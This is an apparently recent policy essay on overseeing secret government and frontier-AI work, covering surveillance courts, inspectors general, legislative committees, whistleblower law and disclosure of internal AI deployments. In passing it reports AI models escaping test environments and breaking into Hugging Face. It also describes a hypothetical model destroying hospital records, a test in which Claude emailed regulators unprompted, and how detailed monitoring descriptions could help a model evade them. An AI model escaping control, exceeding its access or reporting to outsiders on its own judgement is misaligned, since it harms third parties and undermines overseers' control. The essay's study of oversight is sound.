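Critics have long called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp. According to The Washington Times (2018), the court rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first forty years, then refused 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017. Some of the increase probably comes from a change in counting, because the older figures left out most of the changes made before a final ruling. Officials send the court a draft at least a week before they want a decision, and they often rewrite or withdraw it after the judge or the court's staff raise objections.

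The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives two counts of how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court handled applications in 2025. The first covers final applications for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, eight of them with modifications. The second, which is the courts' own, covers 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three altogether, so officials did not get exactly what they first asked for in 100 cases, or 39 per cent. James Boasberg, a former judge on the court, gave a lower figure of about 20 per cent in remarks reported in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. Either figure suggests that the judges read the applications with some care.

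A careful judge can still approve a misleading application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. Horowitz found the errors because he could compare the applications with the FBI's files, which the judges had not seen.

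### The secret meaning of Section 215

The court's most serious failure was in interpreting a published law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to an authorised investigation. In 2006 the government asked for records of who called whom, when and for how long, for nearly every call that the largest American telephone companies handled. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because records of terrorists' calls were somewhere in it. The court agreed, and renewed its permission about every 90 days for years. No judge wrote a full opinion explaining why until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leak exposed the programme.

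Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew how the government was interpreting Section 215, while voters could read only the text of the law. In 2011 the senators warned that Americans would be stunned to learn of the interpretation, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining it. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly", and Wyden could not reveal that he knew the answer was false.

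The judges had also misunderstood what the NSA was doing. They had allowed it to search the records only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism, but in January 2009 the government admitted that the agency was checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked, and the judges had depended on the agency's description of it.

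Later reviewers were much more critical of the programme. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it, and the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court also held it unlawful in May 2015, after hearing both sides. The USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection that year. The act also let the surveillance court appoint independent lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now gives yearly figures for refused applications and these appointments.

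Such figures are a poor guide to how much each approval covers. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, leaving a narrower law from 1998, and the government filed only three applications for business records in 2025. Yet the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, counts 268,369 distinct identifiers, such as telephone numbers, in the information collected. A separate law, Section 702, lets the agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. They had 349,823 such targets in 2025, and the court reviewed only the general rules for choosing them and handling the results. Supervision of AI would probably resemble Section 702, because a judge could examine one training run but not each of the millions of tasks that a model carries out afterwards.

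### Watchdogs whom a president can dismiss

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can compare what officials tell outsiders with what the files contain. The heads of a few agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA, can halt an inquiry to protect national security but must tell Congress when they do. Horowitz's findings on the FBI show how useful inspectors can be.

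Inspectors general are in a much weaker position than they were. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed nearly 20 of them and that his administration paused funding for the council that coordinates their work. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the first dismissals had broken this law, but did not reinstate the inspectors. By July 2026 the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024, and inspectors were producing fewer reports, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). The administration also placed Dennis Kirk, who had co-written part of the conservative policy plan Project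 2025, in the office of the intelligence agencies' inspector general, according to *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'* (Common Dreams).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in a worse state. It should have five members, and it needs three to start an inquiry or finalise its recommendations, according to The Record. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign. One was about to finish her term, and Trump dismissed the other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

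In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the law. They acted under rules the full board had adopted in 2024 for periods without a quorum. Even so, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a civil liberties advocate calling it "a BethCLOB report". The staff may have been right about the law's value, but the board had no dissenting member to tell readers what the report had left out. The damage extends to Europe. LeBlanc told Just Security that an agreement letting companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

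LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district court held their removal unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to cover most commissions that issue regulations, bring lawsuits or decide cases (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The privacy board only investigates and advises, so its members may still have a case. In November 2026 their lawyer told the appeal judges that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's own office (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

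The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still restrain a commission by requiring a quorum, since the commission then cannot act without enough Senate-approved members. This is useful for a regulator that might do too much, but it would let a president disable a watchdog by leaving its seats empty. If Congress creates an inspectorate for secret AI work, the inspectorate would be safer in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. Such an inspectorate could read, test and report, but under the Constitution it could not order a company to stop.

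### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. Ministers can refuse to hand over sensitive information, and the committee can normally examine an operation only after it has finished. Before Parliament sees a report, the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work, though asterisks mark the cuts.

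In 2007 the committee reported that it had seen no evidence of British complicity in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of prisoners. Papers found in Tripoli in 2011 showed that the foreign intelligence service MI6 had helped deliver a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, to Muammar Gaddafi's government. The committee gained stronger powers in 2013 and investigated again. Its 2018 report identified 232 cases in which British officers continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that prisoners were being mistreated. Even with its new powers, the committee could not interview the officers it wanted because the government refused, so it ended the inquiry early.

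A prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and he did not clear it for publication until after the December election. The committee then lapsed, and the new Parliament had to appoint another. In July 2020 the new members rejected Johnson's preferred chair, elected Julian Lewis and published the report within a week. The right to choose a chair helped the committee a good deal, but a right to publish on a fixed date would have helped more.

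### The double black box

AI adds a difficulty that none of these bodies was designed to handle. Secrecy already hides national security decisions from outsiders, and when officials rely on an AI system, neither they nor its makers can fully explain how it reached its answer. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the double black box. The NSA's misunderstood telephone database was a mild case of the problem, since a patient engineer could in principle have worked out what it did.

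Just Security's *The Double Black Box* explains that AI makes each ordinary task of oversight harder. If a strike kills the wrong people, a legislator has to find out whether the fault was in the model, the data, the contractor's tests or the officer who trusted the result. Patel (2025), reviewing the book that makes this argument in full, adds in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that Congress may not even learn that an intelligence report was produced with AI, so it would not know which mistakes to ask about.

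Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require regular reports and prompt notice of certain decisions. She would forbid AI in the command of nuclear weapons. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, a board of experts like the privacy board, and a review by several agencies before any of them uses a high-risk system. She hopes that allies and technology companies will also restrain the government, which needs their help.

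Faiza Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, broadly agrees but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert action is a distinct event with a beginning, and the president signs a document approving it. An AI system may run all day in the background and produce thousands of results, and somebody has to decide which ones Congress should hear about. She also doubts that companies will restrain agencies that buy their products. A company can try, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop two of its safeguards and the administration punished it, but democratic oversight should not depend on a supplier's willingness to lose a customer.

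Congress could address Patel's point about timing by specifying which events require notice. For frontier AI, these might include the start of a secret training run above a certain size, a model's first internal deployment, its escape from a test environment, and an official's decision to override a written safety warning. Each of these events has a date and leaves a record. Legislators would not need to understand every calculation in a model to ask why an official overrode a warning about it.

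The inner black box does not stop overseers from testing a system whose workings nobody can explain, much as regulators approve some medicines before scientists know how they work. Overseers can give the system cases with known answers, look for errors, and read the record of what it did. This requires access to the system itself, which a briefing does not provide.

### What Congress has been told about AI

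In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models and what these meant for cybersecurity. A News, relaying an Axios report, described separate classified sessions that were among the first such briefings for lawmakers. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. The discussions also covered Chinese distillation of American models.

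The companies deserve some credit for holding these useful sessions, but they chose what to present, and nothing in the account suggests that the staff could test the models or read internal records. In a separate briefing, members saw demonstrations of models whose safeguards had been removed. Representative August Pfluger afterwards called the results "very scary" and said that the models needed guardrails. Demonstrations can alarm legislators about the dangers that presenters choose to show them, but do not help them find undisclosed ones.

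Some proposed laws would make reporting compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) still described the first as a bill in August, and the Congressional Research Service listed the second as a discussion draft in July.

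The incident bill would give Congress dates and facts that it now gets only by chance. But the duty begins only when the department receives a report, so Congress would never learn of an incident that a developer misses or hides. To address silence by officials, De Mooy suggests that those who review models should have to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report on time, and that repeated failures should end the programme unless Congress renews it. Given the state of the inspectors general, notifying Congress looks more dependable.

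### What an AI oversight committee would need

Expert staff matter most, since legislators have little time and move between subjects. Congress once had a technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had seen classified material. Carter concluded that a near-perfect space-based missile defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused. Congress closed the office in 1995 to save money.

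An AI committee might start with 20 staff, as the joint atomic committee had, and the same freedom to set their pay, because developers pay engineers far more than Congress does. Some staff would come from those developers and hope to go back, which could make them too close to the companies they oversee. A waiting period before they returned would help, and so would limits on how long legislators could serve on the committee, which the atomic committee didn't have. Long-serving staff can retain knowledge when members change.

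The staff would need to use the models and choose for themselves which logs to read. Oversight bodies in Norway and the Netherlands can already search the intelligence services' computer systems themselves. Suppose a secret project's model has carried out a million tasks and broken its rules in one of every thousand. If staff read 3,000 tasks chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Ten engineers who each read 50 a day could finish in six working days. The calculation does not hold if the developer picks the tasks, because the sample may not be random.

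Random checks would usually miss rare disasters. If there were one violation in every 100,000 tasks, the same sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including any. To find rare violations, the staff would have to search the logs for particular signs, such as a connection to an outside network, and interview engineers in private. In the secret training run imagined earlier, in which a model reached the open internet and destroyed a hospital's records, a search of the network logs should have led the staff to the hospital.

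The atomic committee's control of money is harder to copy, because private investors pay for most frontier research. Even the government's own part may need little new money. Executive Order 14409 relied on funds that Congress had already approved, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the AI clearinghouse in 2027. Officials therefore did not have to return to Congress to explain themselves. Congress could forbid agencies to pay for a secret training run until 30 days after they had notified the committee. This would give both chambers time to pass a law or cut off funds, without creating the kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court has ruled out. Congress would have to rely on ordinary regulation for runs that use no public money.

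The committee should also have to publish reports. The surveillance court released redacted opinions on programmes that officials had long hidden, and Patel infers that agencies could disclose more about their AI than people assume. A law could require a public report twice a year, with visible gaps where the committee had removed secrets. If the president objected to publishing the rest, the full chamber would vote on it. The law should also let a minority of members order an inspection and attach a dissent to the report, since the majority may belong to the president's party. This would only partly meet Sagar's objection that citizens cannot tell when secret oversight has worked, but they could learn from a dissent that it might not have.

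Giving more people access raises the risk of a leak. By the formula used earlier, if 500 people know a secret and each has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a year, the chance of a leak over three years is about 14 per cent. Adding 18 legislators and 20 staff with the same rate raises it to about 15 per cent. If legislators and their staff were ten times as likely as engineers to expose the secret, it would be about 23 per cent. The committee could reduce this risk by letting only a few engineers see the methods, in the developer's own secure rooms, and giving legislators only the findings. Legislators can make most of their decisions, such as whether an official was right to continue after a warning, without knowing how the model was trained.

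## Whistleblowers and the right to dissent

Legislators cannot ask why an official overrode a warning unless somebody tells them about it. In a secret programme, that person is usually an insider, because few others know where to look. In 1966 and again in 1968, Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected internally to its Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. The service convened a panel, which decided to continue the study. Buxtun eventually took his evidence to a reporter. The story appeared in July 1972, and the study ended within months.

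Insiders can also give away secrets that deserve protection. Edward Snowden exposed unlawful surveillance, but according to the House intelligence committee, most of the roughly 1.5 million documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. An AI engineer might find it hard to report an ignored warning without also revealing the training method that prompted it.

### Who may hear a warning

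A whistleblower who goes to a superior usually adds no risk of a leak, because the superior already knows the secret. But the superior may be the person who ignored the warning. A regulator or inspector general is further from the decision. A cleared legislator can threaten a programme's funding but often can't tell voters why. A reporter can tell voters, but foreign intelligence services will also read the article.

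American law treats these listeners very differently depending on who is speaking. In the first column below, the speaker is a safety researcher at a large Californian developer.

| Report to | Company employee | Government contractor's employee | Intelligence officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Protected for grave dangers and some legal breaches | Protected if the manager can investigate misconduct | Protected |
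| Regulator or inspector general | Protected for the same matters | Protected | Protected |
| Legislator | Unclear | Protected | Protected through a set procedure |
| Press | Generally unprotected | Unprotected | Usually a crime if the information is classified |

The contractor laws protect whistleblowers who report gross waste, abuse of authority, breaches of law connected with a contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that these laws do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Contractors' employees at those agencies are covered by the rules for intelligence officers, which give them no right to sue over a reprisal.

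An intelligence officer who wants to take a complaint to Congress normally starts with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency should then pass it to the intelligence committees within a week. In August 2019 an officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress until late September. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

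Ordinary civil servants have more freedom, because the law can protect them even when they give unclassified information to a reporter. That freedom may shrink. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements in federal agencies.

### The rules for AI workers in December 2026

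When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

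California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations may not punish a safety employee for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

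The law has two large gaps. First, it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A data-centre technician who notices a model connecting to an outside network would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Second, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July apparently hurt nobody, so an engineer who had predicted that break-in might not have qualified for the law's protection.

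The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The directive covers only reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself break the law. A researcher in San Francisco could use the anonymous reporting tool run by the European Commission's AI Office, though if she were fired, a European court could probably do little to get her job back.

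The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a responsible person inside the company, but the bill would not protect disclosures to the press. A worker who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive the worker's rights under the bill.

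The bill also covers reports of security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him after he took security concerns to its board, and the bill would protect that kind of report. People who want AI research locked down have their own reason to support the bill, because staff are often the first to know that a secret is badly guarded.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator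 can block, and it was still pending in November. This Congress has only a few weeks left, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026*. If the bill does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. A House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft contained its own whistleblower protections. Unless the final version protects at least the same people, California researchers could lose rights they gained only this year.

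### If the work became classified

A researcher who tells a newspaper about her company's training research risks her job and a lawsuit. If the government classified that research and paid the company to continue it, she would also risk prison, because the Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns inside the government about waste and surveillance before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. They dropped all ten a year later, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then his career was over.

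A whistleblower's protection for reporting through official channels would depend on which agency ran the project. She could probably use the contractor laws if it were the Energy Department, but would have only the weaker protections for intelligence officers if it were the NSA. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover giving secrets to someone without clearance, which is illegal. That might rule out disclosures to California's attorney general, whom SB 53 names as a proper recipient. The European directive also leaves the rules on classified information in place.

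Officials could also remove a researcher from a classified project by withdrawing her security clearance, even if her employer wanted to keep her. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing civil servants' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid officials to withdraw a clearance as a reprisal, but appeals stay within the executive branch.

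Executive Order 14438, signed on 20 November 2026, could also make whistleblowers easier to identify. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials consider privileged. Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026) explains that a company that disobeys could lose its contracts. The order does not mention employees or change the whistleblower laws. But if a committee followed up a researcher's tip by writing to her company, the White House would see the questions and, if the project was small, might be able to work out who she was.

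A bill before Congress would extend contractors' whistleblower protection to reprisals ordered by a federal official. The House debated it on 30 November and put off the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a government project. Leaders would have to resolve a safety objection, not just receive it, and a surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. This could work well in a staff of three hundred, but in a staff of six, colleagues could probably tell from the argument who the dissenter was. The paper also suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard is sensible for reports to cleared overseers, who lose only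 some time to a false alarm. It would be far too loose for disclosures to the press, because someone could use it to defend publishing almost any dangerous method.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

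OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described. They denied that anyone had been fired for raising safety concerns, and said the company was completing contracts with outside assessors.

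Korbak says managers told him orally that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

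Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* observed that early reports did not identify the information involved or the group that received it. OpenAI has not publicly described the further breach or made clear whether all three did the same thing. It is also not publicly known whether a manager had approved what they shared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* is sympathetic to the three but accepts that a company with good reasons for such firings might have legal and ethical grounds for keeping those reasons private. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or an ordinary breach by people who happened to hold strong views.

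The duty to keep secrets and the duty to help an evaluator can conflict even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose METR asks an OpenAI researcher for the record of a model's reasoning just before the model left its test environment. The passage that explains the escape also reveals how OpenAI trained the model to work for long periods. If she sends the passage, she discloses an algorithmic secret, but if she cuts it, METR may misunderstand the escape. Unless someone has settled in advance what METR may see, OpenAI can later fault her for either choice, and careful employees will learn to send less.

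SB 53 would not clearly protect her, because METR is not a government authority or a colleague. Under the Senate bill, she could argue that METR's staff were "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but a court might disagree. Federal trade secrets law protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and METR is neither.

A neutral adjudicator, such as a judge or an arbitrator both sides accepted, could decide much of the OpenAI dispute in private. She could compare the messages to METR with the written policy and with what Korbak's managers had asked him to do. She could also check whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people who complained less, and whether managers had discussed removing the three before the alleged breach. If one of the three claimed retaliation under SB 53, he would first have to show that a protected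 report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

The adjudicator might well reach different answers for the three. She could publish her findings but withhold the material itself, so that the remaining staff learned what was allowed. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without waiting for a ruling. An employment case could not settle the technical dispute over whether OpenAI is losing the ability to monitor its models.

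### When there are fewer people to refuse

Insiders can sometimes stop an abuse without revealing it to the public. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance as lawful. He, the FBI's director and other officials prepared to resign, and President Bush, who needed their cooperation, changed the programme. Voters heard nothing of the dispute at the time. If AI systems did a government's legal and technical work, it would need fewer people to agree.

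In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave an indication of how quickly this could happen. It estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The increase over those six months matters more than the exact share. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share a bias about how much Claude contributed. People still supervised the work, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the staff had nothing to do.

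The formula for leaks also applies to reports of abuse. If 300 people can see that a project is breaking the law, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. If AI systems replaced 26 per cent of them, leaving 222, the chance would still be about 99 per cent. With 30 people it would fall to 45 per cent, and with five to about 10 per cent. Partial automation therefore weakens this safeguard only slightly. Most of the loss comes when few people remain, and a project's leaders might welcome having so few because it also reduces the risk of leaks. Those who remain would probably be senior people who had approved the work, so even 2 per cent could be too high an estimate.

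One response is to require a minimum number of people to see each key decision. The United States forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. For a halt on AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having five or more employees from different divisions regularly state that no prohibited work is under way. A secret project could adapt this by having five people from different teams read every safety warning that an official proposes to override.

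Five witnesses who are unlikely to speak would add little, as the 10 per cent figure shows. But if a legal duty to report and protection from reprisal raised each person's chance of speaking to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five spoke would be 67 per cent. Without those measures, it would take about 55 people to reach the same chance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. This would be hard to copy in a government project because there would be no fine from which to pay them.

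Project leaders could still fill the five places with friends, or send the members more decisions than they could read. An outside body should therefore choose at least two of the five, and the rule should cover only a few events with specific dates, such as those that might require notice to Congress. Including five more people slightly raises the risk of a leak, but that risk seems worth accepting.

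Another proposal is to let AI systems report wrongdoing. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 an email tool, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of faked clinical trials, and the model wrote to regulators and a news organisation. Anthropic had invented the company and the evidence, and a foreign spy could also fabricate evidence to trick a model into sending out real secrets. A model that handles a million tasks a day and wrongly reports a crime in one of every 100,000 would make ten false accusations a day. And engineers who find a model sending files to strangers cannot easily tell whether it is reporting a crime or escaping.

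Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that reporting to outsiders without permission might be justified in principle, but that Claude should basically rule it out for now. It doubted Claude's judgement and noted that society had no arrangements for receiving such reports. This rule is reasonable for a commercial model, but in a secret project with very few staff it would leave almost nobody to object.

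A narrower arrangement would let a model refuse to continue and send a report to only one fixed recipient, such as a cleared inspector who had agreed to receive it. A person would check each report before acting on it. Staff might speak less freely to a model that could report them, so it should be allowed to report only a short, published list of serious acts, such as hiding a failed safety test from an overseer.

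No whistleblower law would protect an AI model that reported wrongdoing, and the company could train it to stop objecting. To check for this, an inspector would need to occasionally plant false evidence of a serious crime, without warning the company, and see whether the model reported it.

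## What can be disclosed without revealing the methods

The public would depend less on inspectors and whistleblowers if developers routinely published the facts that rivals can't use. Several writers have proposed that a developer keep its model weights and training methods secret but tell the public what its systems can do, how it wants them to behave, why it thinks they are safe and who makes the decisions.

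### A public safety case

Daniel Kokotajlo offers one version in his article for the AI Futures Project, which argues that a small, secretive group would judge safety badly. He would begin by asking chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Companies would then take on four duties, through voluntary commitments, regulations or executive orders:

1. Once a model reaches an agreed score on certain tests, publish the company's best internal results on every ability of interest.
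2. Let at least 10,000 outside researchers use, under heavy monitoring, every model that the company still uses internally, so that they can look for flaws and study how to make the models safe.
3. Publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments from the public.
4. Encourage employees to discuss the safety case in public, including critically, without having the company vet what they write.

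In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball also proposed that developers publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether a model that behaves oddly has gone wrong or is doing what its developer wanted.

Giving 10,000 researchers access to the model is the boldest of these ideas. They would not receive the weights, but they could use the model's answers to train a copy. Epoch AI estimates that 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, or only 400,000 per researcher. A single spy would need thousands of times that many, which the company would notice. A few hundred people working together might escape notice, so the company would have to look for patterns across accounts.

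The fourth duty creates a different risk, because an engineer who criticises the safety case might accidentally reveal a training method. A company could give staff a short list of technical subjects to avoid. That seems better than vetting their posts in advance, which would let managers delay criticism they disliked.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

Kokotajlo's article leaves open what a company should report about models it uses for its own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for companies to answer. The questions cover any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems that models run on. Charnock and colleagues include released models because a model that helps to build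 its successor can do the same damage whether or not customers can use it. Earlier writers usually counted only models that nobody outside the company could use.

Four of the questions concern capabilities. How is the internal model related to the company's released ones? How does it score on a few public tests of skill at AI research? What share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those doing privileged work? In which areas, such as hacking, is the internal model well ahead of the models the public can use? A competitor could learn from the answers about a new training run or a change in research strategy. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving details of a model's origins to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. They would publish the computing figures only in summary, or keep them private if publication might encourage rivals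 to race.

Another three questions are about use: which tasks the models perform; whether they usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days; and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how. The last may be the most useful of the fifteen, because the answer shows outsiders whether people still supervise the making of the next model and reveals almost nothing about the method. It has to include how experts review the changes. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report that experts reviewed every change when one engineer was approving 500 a day, with less than a minute for each.

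On safety, a developer would describe its safeguards, explain how it had tried to defeat them, and report the model's scores on tests for bad behaviour and for how easily people can monitor it. Charnock and colleagues note that explaining how a company trains a model to behave well generally exposes no particular weakness, but a detailed description of its monitoring system could show an attacker, or the model itself, what to avoid. They would publish a general account and send the details to trusted outsiders through secure channels.

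The remaining five questions cover governance:

- which uses the company forbids;
- what rules and reporting channels its staff have;
- which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond;
- how it reviews its practices;
- roughly how many people, and how senior, have access to the models.

Most of this information would embarrass a company at worst. But a company that must publish bad news about itself may stop looking for it, and one with weak rules may defend them by pointing to a competitor whose rules are weaker. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews to address the first problem. These would encourage companies to be frank with a reviewer, though voters would learn less.

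If 15 answers are too many, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: the behaviours a company watches for, its safeguards, the gap between its internal and public models, and the share of training changes that experts review. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The researchers prefer regular reports to a section in each new release's documentation, because a company can use a model for months without releasing anything. If little had changed, the report could mostly confirm the previous one.

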